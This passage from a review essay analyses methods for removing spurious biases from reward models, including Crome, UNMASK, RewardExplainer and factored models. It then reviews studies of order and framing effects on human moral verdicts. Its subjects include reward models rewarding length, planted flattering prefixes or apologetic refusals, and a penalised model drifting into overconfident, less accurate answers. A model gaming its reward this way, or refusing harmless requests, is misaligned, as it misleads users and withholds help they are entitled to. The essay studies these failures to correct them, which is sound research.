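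An adversary learns to predict the annotators' choices from the block of 512, while the rest of the model learns to prevent it. Xia and colleagues used a similar adversary to hide dialect, a feature they had specified, but this one can use anything in the block that predicts the labels. Another loss term requires the two blocks together to preserve the original information, and two more limit how much each block can carry.

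This procedure doesn't specify that length is irrelevant. If annotators favour long answers, length helps to predict their choices. The adversary would then use length information in the block of 512, and training would push that information out, perhaps into the block that determines the score. "Irrelevant" here means "no help in predicting the labels", which is a poor definition when the labels themselves are biased. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume relevant and spurious factors can be separated. The limit on the smaller block may still help if it leaves no room for weak cues.

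Yang and colleagues use the same list of irrelevant features to test the model. In the length test, they grouped correct solutions to mathematics problems by length and compared the groups' average scores. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for their model, 0.09 for Wang and colleagues' penalty and 0.12 for ODIN, an earlier method that gives length a separate score. Without the adversary, the standard deviation for their model rose to 0.13.

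Ignoring length is easier to justify here than in ordinary conversation, because a solution's correctness doesn't depend on its length and each test pair contains a correct and an incorrect solution. But the groups contain solutions to different problems, and harder problems may need longer solutions, so some of the variation in the other models' scores may reflect difficulty rather than length.

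The sycophancy test used the prefix "Sure, here is the response:". As in the experiment with "Yes, you are right.", the researchers added it to chosen answers with 80 percent probability and to rejected ones with 20 percent. In the test data, the probability was 30 percent for both. An ordinary reward model picked the preferred answer in 59.2 percent of pairs, 11.4 points fewer than an ordinary model trained on unaltered data. The factored model lost only 1.7 points and reached 70.6 percent, compared with 67.1 percent for Wang and colleagues' penalty. This is good evidence that the model can resist a planted phrase. But the prefix doesn't agree with any claim, so the test is even weaker evidence about sycophancy than the experiment it imitates.

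### Comparing models' choices with people's

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) justifies its list of irrelevant features differently, by checking whether reward models favor each feature more than people do. The five features are length, structure (mainly the use of lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. To test each one, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both.

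For each feature, three people judged each of 100 such pairs, and the majority decided. The main measure, called miscalibration, is the share of pairs on which a reward model disagreed with this majority. Across four reward models and all five features, miscalibration averaged 39.4 percent. The models chose the longer version in 60.1 percent of pairs, and people in 33.7 percent. For jargon, the figures were 47.5 and 20.9 percent. But the models strongly preferred structured answers, as people did, and miscalibration for structure was only 12.6 percent.

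Bharadwaj and colleagues say that an ideal model should choose the version with the feature about as often as people do, which for structured answers is most of the time. This standard is not counterfactual invariance, since a model indifferent to structure would fail it.

The retraining goes past invariance by teaching the reward model to penalize the feature. The researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept that answer as the rejected one. In these new pairs, the feature appears only in rejected answers. A pair penalty would instead have trained the model to give an answer the same score with or without the feature.

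Retraining lowered the average mismatch from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, with almost no change in performance on a general test of reward models. The table shows how the features differed. Agreement is 100 percent for a pair when all three people made the same choice and 67 percent when they split two to one. This measure excludes ties and three-way splits.

| Feature | Change in mismatch (points) | 95% interval | Agreement among people (%) |
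|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 | 85.7 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 | 77.3 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 | 71.9 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 | 74.1 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 | 80.7 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance. Three people choosing at random would score 75 percent on the agreement measure, or slightly less if they sometimes answered "tie", and agreement for length and sycophancy is no better. People tended to prefer the shorter version overall, but their verdict on any single pair is a weak standard for judging a model.

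The mismatch can also fall because a model has learned to avoid technical words, and the measure doesn't distinguish this from learning to judge the content. People chose the version with jargon in only 20.9 percent of pairs, so a model that always rejected jargon would disagree with them in 20.9 percent. The retrained models still disagreed with people on more than 30 percent of the jargon pairs. A crude rule against jargon would have had a lower mismatch, and the new training pairs encourage such a rule.

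### Human judgment as the standard and the thing to correct

The original training labels also came from human annotators, who tended to choose answers with some of these features. When only one of two answers had a list, they chose it 65.5 percent of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4 percent of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore use one set of human judgments to correct a model trained on another.

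This can be reasonable if the second set comes from better conditions. In the training data, annotators may have chosen answers with jargon because those answers were also more accurate. The new pairs differ mainly in jargon, and participants had to explain each choice in writing. If most participants reject jargon under these conditions, that is evidence that they don't value it for its own sake and that the model wrongly learned to favor it from the earlier choices.

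The comparison can't reveal a fault that persists under the better conditions. People chose the more flattering answer in about half of the pairs. The reward models chose it less often even before retraining, and retraining lowered their rate further. Their mismatch with human choices rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent, which Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute to overcorrection. A developer who thinks flattery is bad for people even when they enjoy it would call the lower rate an improvement. Likewise, if people like lists because lists look organised, a model that shares their taste will pass the check.

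The vagueness result is also weaker because three of the researchers judged the pairs themselves, as the questions needed specialist knowledge. They had already written that a preference for vague answers to such questions "would represent a clear flaw", so their high agreement may reflect a view they shared before seeing the answers. That view is easy to defend for scientific questions, but the check adds little support here for their decision to put vagueness on the list.

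### When length is part of quality

The case for treating length as a nuisance is strong on average. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Singhal and colleagues, in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement chatbots gain from preference training. The paper also reports that correcting an automatic chatbot ranking for length raised its agreement with a ranking based on people's votes from 0.94 to 0.98. This second result again uses human preferences as the standard.

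A longer answer can be better because of what the extra words say. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o had instructions to change only the length of an answer. The short version lists three benefits of exercise. The long version is wordier, but it also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and names jogging and cycling. Someone who prefers the longer version may want that advice, so the pair doesn't isolate the effect of length.

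*Judging the Judges* (2026) tries to separate the effects of length and quality on language models that grade answers. It uses pairs in which the longer answer adds only filler, and pairs in which the longer answer is complete and the shorter one is cut off. A grader that responds only to length should choose the longer answer in both kinds of pair, while one that responds only to quality should choose it only in the second. Three of the models chose the complete answer in 88 to 100 percent of the second kind of pair, but they also tended to prefer the answers with filler. They therefore seem to respond to both length and quality, and a penalty that removed their preference for longer answers could also make them worse at recognising incomplete ones.

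A narrower requirement avoids some of this. *One Bias After Another* (2026) aims to remove length effects among equally correct answers, rather than to achieve "global length neutrality". For each question, it compares a concise correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a correct answer padded to nearly three times the length. An older reward model favoured the padding, while some newer ones penalized it. Both are faults under this requirement, particularly if the length of a correct answer makes the model prefer an incorrect one. Applying the requirement depends on knowing which answers are correct. An answer key is enough for arithmetic, but for advice about a quarrel with a friend, someone has to decide whether a third paragraph considers the friend's side or is only padding.

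Even where length is mostly padding, removing it can introduce a different problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports training a small Llama model on reward scores minus a penalty for each token. The model's answers became shorter but expressed more confidence, and fewer of its free-form answers to factual questions were correct. Its scores on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed the same, so the penalty caused the changes.

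The explanation in *Reward Bias Substitution* is that features such as length and confidence are correlated, so a model that can no longer gain reward through one will exploit another. The researchers reviewed 30 published methods for correcting preference-trained models and found none that reported enough evidence to rule this out. They recommend measuring confidence and sycophancy as well as length after any correction. As with length, each added feature raises the question of whether it is an irrelevant influence or a sign of a better answer. A confident tone, for example, may be a bluff, or it may be justified because the answer is correct.

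## Reward models trained without a list of irrelevant features

A list of irrelevant features covers only those its author has thought of. Yang and colleagues' method needs no list, but it works poorly when the labels are biased. Other researchers have tried listing the features that matter, looking for what all annotators have in common, or having software search for shortcuts. These methods all still need knowledge of what makes an answer good, and they differ mainly in where they introduce it.

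### Listing what matters

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, describe a method from Google DeepMind called Crome. They divide the features of an answer into causal attributes, which determine its quality, and spurious attributes, which merely correlate with people's choices. For a question Q and an answer A with causal attributes C(A), they assume that the true reward is

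R*(Q, A) = f*(Q, C(A)).

Two answers with the same causal attributes therefore deserve the same reward, even if they differ in other ways. This is counterfactual invariance to everything outside C(A). Srivastava and colleagues also assume that the link between causal attributes and reward would stay the same with different annotators, while the correlations between spurious attributes and reward might change.

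The researchers use a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to decide what belongs in C(A), because neither assumption determines it. They give it a question with two example answers and ask for the five most important attributes for rating an answer. Gemini then improves the rejected answer on one attribute at a time and worsens the chosen answer on one attribute at a time. Each rewrite forms a new training pair with its original. The labels follow from the instructions, so an improved version ranks above its original, and an original ranks above its degraded version.

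If a rewrite changes only the accuracy of an answer, both versions have the same length, tone and layout, so the reward model can't use those features to tell them apart, even if nobody has listed them. Srivastava and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealized case in which every edit is perfect and changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. The error in the learned reward then grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. Real rewrites break the second condition, since a more complete answer is usually longer.

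Srivastava and colleagues therefore add pairs labeled as ties. They take two answers to one question, perhaps about global warming, and place them under an unrelated question, such as how to poach an egg. Neither answer is any help, so neither should win. Training minimizes

−Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) − (λ/2) Σ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)],

where the first sum covers the original and rewritten pairs, and d is the difference between the two scores in a tied pair. The second term is a pair penalty, and λ is 1 in the experiments. The penalty for one pair is lowest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal. It rises to 0.81 for a gap of one point and 1.13 for a gap of two.

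These ties don't require invariance in comparisons between relevant answers, where it matters. Suppose a reward model raises an answer's score for using bullet points only when the answer is on topic. It gives equal scores to two off-topic answers about poached eggs, as the tie labels require, but still favors bullet points between two relevant answers. Srivastava and colleagues themselves say the ties teach the model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant. Experiments are needed to show whether the training also weakens the preference among relevant answers.

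### One question about global warming

Srivastava and colleagues give one full example, in which a user asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. Both answers list greenhouse gas emissions and changes in land use in a table. The chosen answer also explains how each causes warming and mentions that there are other causes. The rejected answer is shorter and ends by referring the user to a "Table 1" that doesn't exist.

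Gemini listed five attributes with importance scores: accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1). To make the chosen answer less accurate, it wrote that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter". To worsen the format, it turned the table into running text. To make the answer less concise, it added "Sure, I can definitely help you with that!" and repeated several points. The original answer is preferred to each of these versions.

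Srivastava and colleagues give length and formatting as typical spurious attributes, but both appear on Gemini's list of things that matter for this question, as conciseness and format. That is reasonable, because the user asked for a table and padding wastes their time. A fixed list of irrelevant features can't make such exceptions. The drawback is that the method relies on Gemini's classification, for each question, of layout as a nuisance or as part of an answer's quality.

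Gemini's decisions are sometimes wrong. Its less clear version of the chosen answer omits the explanation of how the gases trap heat, which makes it less complete as well, but it still passed an automatic check that only clarity had changed. The chosen answer also wrongly claims that clearing a forest makes land reflect less sunlight. Cleared land usually reflects more, because forests are dark, and deforestation warms the planet mainly by releasing carbon. The less clear version leaves out this claim, so the preferred answer in the resulting pair is the one with the error.

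Pairs that differ in one attribute teach a reward model which direction is better, but not how to trade one attribute against another. The importance scores don't appear in the training formula, so the model can learn these trade-offs only from the original preference labels. The trade-offs are often the hard part of moral questions. For advice on whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth, Gemini might list honesty and kindness, and few people would object to either, but they would disagree about which should take priority.

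### Results with and without ties

Srivastava and colleagues started with about 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, and rewriting and filtering produced a training set about 3.5 times as large. UltraFeedback's ratings came from an AI model, although Srivastava and colleagues call the comparisons human preferences. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. They mainly compared their method with RRM, an earlier method that adds training pairs by mixing answers from different questions but doesn't rewrite them.

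The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over three training runs, for reward models that are built on Gemma-2-9B and compare two answers directly. The last column gives accuracy on UltraFeedback comparisons held back from training.

| Training method | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 74.6 |
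| RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 75.2 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 | 74.0 |

The main claim is that Crome beats RRM by up to 5.4 points on average and 13.2 points on safety. Averaged over three runs, the gains are 5.3 and 12.4 points. For a reward model that scores each answer separately with the Bradley-Terry formula, the average gain was 2.0 points, and accuracy on hard chat fell by 3.3 points. Crome had a higher average than RRM in all six comparisons, which covered three base models and both kinds of reward model, but it did worse on hard chat in three of them.

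The researchers also used reWordBench, which alters the RewardBench items in ways that shouldn't affect the ranking, such as adding typos, paraphrasing or inserting irrelevant text. Crome chose the better answer 72.7 percent of the time and RRM 64.7 percent. This is good evidence that Crome reduces sensitivity to features nobody named during training.

Crome matched the held-out UltraFeedback labels slightly less often than ordinary training did, so its gains come from the added pairs rather than from learning the original preferences better. The labels on those pairs depend on how Gemini distinguishes better answers from worse ones. The large gain on safety may also come from Gemini, which Google trained to recognize harmful requests, but the experiment doesn't test this.

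Replacing Gemini with a smaller open model, Gemma-3-27B, reduced Crome's gain over RRM from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining gain as a sign that Crome does more than pass on the language model's knowledge. They may be right, but losing half or more of the gain suggests that this knowledge contributes a great deal.

Srivastava and colleagues also compared kinds of ties. Training on the attribute rewrites alone did worse on both tests than any version with ties. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best result on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content while keeping the rejected answer's style. This fits the objection about bullet points, because these ties compare styles in answers that are on topic. They are harder to produce,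 though, and the content often didn't match exactly.

Crome thus replaces a list of irrelevant features with a list of relevant ones. The new list can be much shorter and can vary with the question, but each entry requires more knowledge. A developer who penalizes length only has to believe that length shouldn't count, whereas Gemini has to identify which changes would make an answer more accurate or more complete. For a moral dilemma, it would have to identify what makes advice fairer, and a reward model trained on the result would learn Gemini's standard of fairness.

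### What all annotators respond to

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) try to separate relevant from irrelevant features mathematically. They assume that a text reflects variables researchers can't observe directly, such as its accuracy, tone and level of detail.

In the easier case, researchers have a surrogate, a measurable stand-in for the spurious feature, such as word count. Ng and colleagues define the "bias-free" variables as those that are statistically independent of the surrogate. They prove that a model can recover these if the remaining variables change enough when the surrogate changes. Someone still has to choose the surrogate, and the definition counts even useful features as spurious if they are statistically dependent on it. For example, if longer answers tend to be more detailed, detail counts as spurious.

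The more ambitious result needs no surrogate. It uses differences between annotators. The reward that annotator k gives to a text is

R_k = W_k · Z_k + noise,

where Z_k contains the hidden variables that this annotator responds to and W_k contains the weight they give to each. Ng and colleagues prove that the bias-free variables can be recovered under these main conditions:

- each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of hidden variables, as in the formula;
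- the texts vary enough, and so do the weights, with at least as many independent patterns of weights as there are hidden variables;
- every annotator responds to every bias-free variable;
- no spurious variable influences every annotator.

For example, suppose all annotators care about accuracy and kindness. Some also favor long answers, others confident ones, and others lists. Only accuracy and kindness influence everyone, so the method keeps those two and discards the rest, without anyone having to specify that length is irrelevant.

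Ng and colleagues distinguish causal factors from spurious ones by whether everyone uses them. They acknowledge that a spurious factor used by everyone "would be indistinguishable from a true causal one", so their conditions assume that no such factor exists. The data can't confirm this assumption.

Unanimity is a poor test of moral relevance. The method keeps only features that influence every annotator, so if even one is indifferent to kindness, it discards kindness along with length. It would probably discard the suffering of animals too, because some people give it no weight. It would also keep any prejudice that all the annotators share, a risk that Jiang and colleagues accepted with Delphi. Recruiting a more varied group makes a shared prejudice less likely, but it also leaves fewer moral considerations that every member responds to.

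The conditions also don't require annotators to agree. A variable counts as shared if everyone responds to it, even in opposite directions. Suppose half the annotators prefer answers that praise religion and the other half prefer answers that don't. The method would keep praise of religion as a bias-free variable, although it is the kind of influence on which people differ.

Even under the right conditions, the method recovers the shared variables only as a group. It may return two numbers that each mix accuracy and kindness, but together contain all the information about both. A developer couldn't tell from these numbers which features the method had kept, so mistakes would be hard to notice. The result is also untested in practice, because Ng and colleagues' training method and experiments cover only the case with a surrogate.

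### Searching the data for shortcuts

Automatic search produces a readable list of suspicious features. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a system that proposes possible shortcuts, checks them against the data, and then tests whether a trained classifier uses them.

A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels. It proposes surface patterns that recur in the texts but aren't logically necessary for the task, and writes each pattern as a short function that returns true or false for any text. For example, a function might check whether a sentence contains "never". A second language model checks the code, and the system merges patterns that overlap heavily.

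The system then uses an odds ratio to measure how strongly each pattern predicts a label. This is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. In MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs that Veitch and colleagues also used, the word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction. A pattern has to pass a significance test in one part of the data and again in another.

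A pattern can predict the label even if the classifier doesn't use it. To test whether it does, UNMASK has GPT-4o edit texts to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and Qwen3-32B confirms that the meaning is unchanged. If the classifier's probability for the associated label then falls far enough, UNMASK counts the pattern as a shortcut. The original and edited texts are counterfactual pairs, so this tests invariance directly, to the extent that the edits succeed.

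On MNLI, the system selected ten patterns, including the known effects of negation and word overlap between the two sentences. The classifier BERT used nine of them, and RoBERTa, a later model of similar design, used six. One pattern with an odds ratio of 10.01 had no clear effect on either model, so a strong correlation in the data did not prove that a classifier relied on the pattern.

On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments with toxicity labels, six of the ten selected patterns contained identity words, covering all of the eight groups annotators had marked except "male" and "female". Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to build training groups in which each label was equally common with and without each pattern, then retrained the last layer of the classifiers. Among 16 groups defined by identity and toxicity, the lowest group accuracy rose from 59.0 to 71.8 percent for BERT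 and from 55.7 to 72.1 percent for RoBERTa. An earlier study with hand-labeled groups reached 70.1 percent with BERT. So the search can replace much of the work of listing identity words.

With another correction method, UNMASK's patterns did worse than a list of ten words that predict the labels, all of them insults. BERT's accuracy on the worst group was 66.0 percent with the patterns and 69.3 percent with the words. The patterns gave higher accuracy than the words on harmless comments about all eight groups, but lower accuracy on toxic comments about all eight.

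### Insults, praise and apologetic refusals

UNMASK also found a pattern of derogatory language in CivilComments. Unlike an identity word, an insult is often a good reason to call a comment toxic. The system put both on the same list, and the retraining of RoBERTa used all ten patterns. The editing test is also less reliable for insults, because it is hard to remove an insult from an abusive comment without making the comment less abusive, in which case the classifier's score should fall.

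Ravuru and Srivastava argue, using film reviews as evidence, that the editing test can distinguish a shortcut from the substance of a task. Words of praise and blame predicted the labels well in two review datasets, with average odds ratios of about 5, but none of the thirteen such patterns they tested on BERT counted as a shortcut. They expected this because reviews express sentiment through such words. An edit that removes "excellent" but keeps the review positive has to praise the film in other words, and a classifier that recognizes the new wording as praise will give the review the same label.

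The film test used one model and one training run, but its logic is sound. It depends on being able to judge whether an edited text still deserves its old label. Here the second language model makes that judgment, and in an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label. The judgment is fairly easy for film reviews and sentence pairs, but for a moral verdict it requires knowing whether the changed detail matters morally.

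The problem is clearest in RewardBench2, a test of reward models on which Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the statistical search, with no classifier to examine. In its safety section, apologetic refusals such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" predicted the preferred answer with an odds ratio of 161, and nearly every answer that contained one was the preferred answer. By the system's statistical standard, these refusals are a far stronger candidate for a shortcut than the word "never".

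However, refusing may be the correct response to the requests in a safety test. Refusing is better when a user asks for instructions for making a nerve agent, and only the apology is a matter of style, but the same refusal is a mistake when a user asks how to kill a frozen computer program. A reward model that favored refusals only for dangerous requests and one that favored them for every request could both do well on a test with only dangerous requests, so the odds ratio can't distinguish between them.

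An editing test could separate the apology from the refusal by removing "I'm sorry" and keeping the rest. Another test could keep the refusal and change the request from dangerous to harmless, but someone has to decide which requests are harmless, and people disagree about many of them. When an adult asks at what dose a recreational drug becomes dangerous, some people would want an answer because it could prevent an overdose, and others would want a refusal. The first group would consider a preference for refusing to be a bias in the labels, while the second would consider the labels correct.

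The search did better with features that are easier to classify. Answers to mathematics questions were more likely to be preferred if they opened like a teacher's explanation, and markdown headers predicted preferences in questions about facts. Few people would defend either feature as a sign of correctness. In the part about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed. Patterns must be written as code, so UNMASK can't find shortcuts such as a condescending tone or a slanted choice of topic.

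### Explanations tested on the reward model

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a particular reward model scored one answer above another. The explanations are short descriptions of behavior, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context". GPT-4o writes the initial training examples, and the explainer then proposes several explanations for each pair of answers.

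To test an explanation, another language model adds the described behavior to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the addition raises the reward and the removal lowers it. He and colleagues then train the explainer to prefer passing explanations to failing ones.

In one example, a user asked why cattle can fly. The lower-scoring answer said that cattle can't naturally fly, but also seemed to accept that they have wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. Removing the direct opening from the higher-scoring answer lowered that answer's score from 7.06 to 5.75. The explanation therefore passed, but the added sentence also corrects a muddled answer, so part of the increase may reflect accuracy rather than directness.

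He and colleagues tested the explainers on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models. For one of these, FsfairX, learning from the edits raised the share of the best explainer's explanations that passed both edits from 32.3 to 48.4 percent, compared with 35.6 percent for GPT-4o. The best explainers for the other two reward models reached 41.4 and 45.3 percent, so most explanations still failed for all three.

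These tests show what a reward model responds to, but not which of those features are irrelevant. To find biases in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues collected explanations for 50 pairs and kept those that seemed unrelated to real quality. They used GPT-5.5 to filter these explanations, and report that they reviewed all AI-assisted material themselves. Their method still produced a list of irrelevant features, made up of six supposed biases: padding, polished language, repeating the user's own details, adding neighboring topics, assertive wording, and stating uncertainty in numbers.

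Some of these choices are open to dispute. He and colleagues illustrate numerical uncertainty with a question about a model whose expected accuracy is around 70 percent, with variation of about 2 points between runs. The supposedly biased answer gives "roughly 80–90% confidence" that the result will stay close to 70 percent. Nothing in the question supports that figure, so rewarding it would be a mistake. But a likely range of 68 to 72 percent would also express uncertainty in numbers, and it would be more useful than "around 70 percent" alone. A reward model that learned to penalize all numerical statements of uncertainty would penalize justified estimates as well as invented ones.

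He and colleagues also found that RM-Mistral-7B favored explanations broken down into ordered steps, and they counted this structure as a real improvement in quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues had classified structure, mainly the use of lists, as one of their five irrelevant features. The two features overlap but aren't identical, and testing a reward model with more edits wouldn't show which team had classified structure correctly.

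To reduce these biases, He and colleagues used a method similar to Bharadwaj and colleagues'. They had GPT-4o add one of the biases to the rejected answer in a pair, then trained the reward model to keep rejecting that answer. The table gives percent accuracy on two tests of resistance to superficial features. The "general" columns are for models trained on the same amount of ordinary preference data instead.

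| Reward model | RewardHackBench, original | General | Targeted | JudgeBiasBench, original | General | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced more than half of the improvement for every reward model. The evidence for targeting specific biases is stronger on JudgeBiasBench, where targeting them added 5.3 points for FsfairX and 4.4 for RM-Mistral-7B beyond the effect of ordinary data. For Skywork, which started with the highest scores on both tests, targeting added less than half a point on either. Accuracy on a general test of judgment changed by less than two points for all three models.

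*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a predefined set of attributes, including length, confidence and sycophancy, and a correction for each, then automates the choice of which corrections to apply to a new dataset. It ranks the attributes by how closely each one varies with the reward scores and how much its correction would change those scores. It then applies the highest-ranked corrections without knowing which answers people preferred. The ranking measures how strongly an attribute influences the scores, but not whether the attribute is irrelevant. If a reward model gives high scores to confident answers because the confident answers in that dataset are correct, confidence will rank highly and the system may correct for it.

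## Order, wording and mood in human moral verdicts

The order in which a person reads two moral cases can change their verdict on both, even though order, unlike an answer's length or confident tone, is not part of what they are judging. Psychologists have measured how much order, wording and mood shift moral verdicts. A few of their experiments tested professional philosophers, who should be the hardest people to sway.

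### Trolley cases in two orders

The best-known test cases are versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch version, someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the Push version, someone pushes a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of it, which kills the hiker and saves the five. Many people accept diverting the boxcar but not pushing the hiker.

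Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave cases like these in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Order shifted all three groups' verdicts by similar amounts. People who read Push first tended to condemn both acts equally, while those who read Switch first more often accepted the diversion but still condemned the push.

Order also seemed to affect philosophers' principles. The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means to a good outcome is worse than harming someone as a side effect, which would explain why pushing is worse than diverting. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62 percent of philosophers who read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who read Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases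 favored the same answer, the figures were 70 and 28 percent. He suspects that the order determined some philosophers' verdicts and that they then picked a principle to fit.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, repeated the test with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. Everyone read Switch. Half also read Push, and the other half read Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path. The last column gives d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

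| Case | Average rating when read first | Average rating when read second | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

The average verdict on Switch moved from the good side of the scale to the bad side. Philosophers shifted about as much as the other academics, in a study large enough to detect even a small difference between the groups. Half of the participants were told to consider other versions of each case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the rest, but order affected them just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these cases, or a stable opinion about them, were no less affected by order.

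The effect on principles did not reappear. This time 59 percent of philosophers endorsed double effect after reading Switch first and 62 percent after reading it second. The evidence that order changes verdicts on cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes which principles people endorse.

*Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) proposes that only verdicts on normally acceptable acts can shift, and only right after a case in which the act seems unacceptable. The 2015 results roughly fit this, since verdicts on Switch shifted the most. But verdicts on Push also shifted a little, with people judging it less bad after Switch.

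### Do framing effects discredit moral intuitions?

Philosophers often use the term "framing effects" for shifts in judgment caused by order or wording. In *Framing moral intuitions*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) used these effects to argue against relying on moral intuitions, meaning moral beliefs that a person holds without inferring them from other beliefs. He reasoned that such beliefs are unreliable in circumstances where irrelevant factors change them, that experiments show this happens in many circumstances, and that we ought to know this. He concluded that nobody is justified in holding moral intuitions in those circumstances without independent support.

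Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that the size of the effect matters as well as its existence. One of her examples is an experiment by Haidt and Baron in which a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. Lying to a friend was rated worse than telling the same lie to a stranger by 88 percent of participants who read about the stranger first and 66 percent of those who read about the friend first. She infers that order determined 22 percent of these verdicts and left 78 percent unchanged.

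In the studies that found an effect, 80 percent of verdicts on average stayed the same. Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of an unjustified belief had a 45 percent chance of error, so Demaree-Cotton thinks he has not made his case. She also expects verdicts on everyday matters to be steadier, because trolley cases are strange and people rarely have firm views about them.

However, her 78 percent is the highest figure that fits the data. Different people read the two orders, so nobody observed how one person would have answered in both. If some people shift against the trend, their shifts cancel some of the others in the totals. With 88 percent in one order and 66 in the other, anywhere from 22 to 46 percent of verdicts could depend on order. Fawkes and Evans's stable and flipping worlds have the same ambiguity. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021)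 also argue that comparing separate groups can't accurately estimate the size of framing effects. They tested four types of framing effect within the same people and report that their results strengthen the evidence that some moral judgments are unreliable.

Several influences may also act at once. If each of three independent influences determined 20 percent of verdicts, about half of all verdicts (0.8³, or 51 percent) would be unaffected by any of them. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges this worry but knows of no studies of how such influences combine.

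In another defense of philosophers, *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini argues that the 2012 experiment probably measured passing reactions, whereas moral theory relies on what John Rawls called considered judgments, which are confident, stable and attentive to the details of a case. The 2015 finding about philosophers with stable opinions weakens this defense, though it relies on self-reports. Either way, the defense hardly applies to training labels, since crowdworkers who label scenarios in bulk probably give mostly first reactions.

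A shift can matter for training a model even if most verdicts stay the same. In another of Haidt and Baron's comparisons, 66 percent of participants judged a harmful act worse than a harmful omission when they read about the omission first, but 39 percent did when they read about the act first. A dataset that records the majority verdict would contain opposite labels depending on the order.

### Disgust from an unrelated source

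Experiments on mood have concentrated on incidental disgust, which comes from something unrelated to the case, such as a bad smell or taste. Landy and Goodwin (2015) explain in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* that researchers favor disgust over anger because it offers a cleaner test of whether a feeling alone can make a verdict harsher. Anger usually involves the belief that someone has done wrong, but people can feel disgust at a rotting carcass without thinking anyone has.

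Landy and Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished studies that induced disgust before or during a moral judgment task. On average, disgust made verdicts slightly harsher (d = 0.11), with the largest effects for tastes and smells. The average effect is less than a fifth of the effect of order on Switch. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen disgusted participant has a 53 percent chance of giving a harsher rating than one in the comparison group. For Switch, a randomly chosen person who read it second has a 67 percent chance of giving a harsher rating than one who read it first.

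Even the small effect may not be real. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for signs of this, the estimate fell to −0.01. They also consider 0.11 an upper limit because many of the experiments had other flaws that could have produced a difference. Some kinds of disgust may still affect moral judgments, but these results give developers little reason to correct moral labels for disgust.

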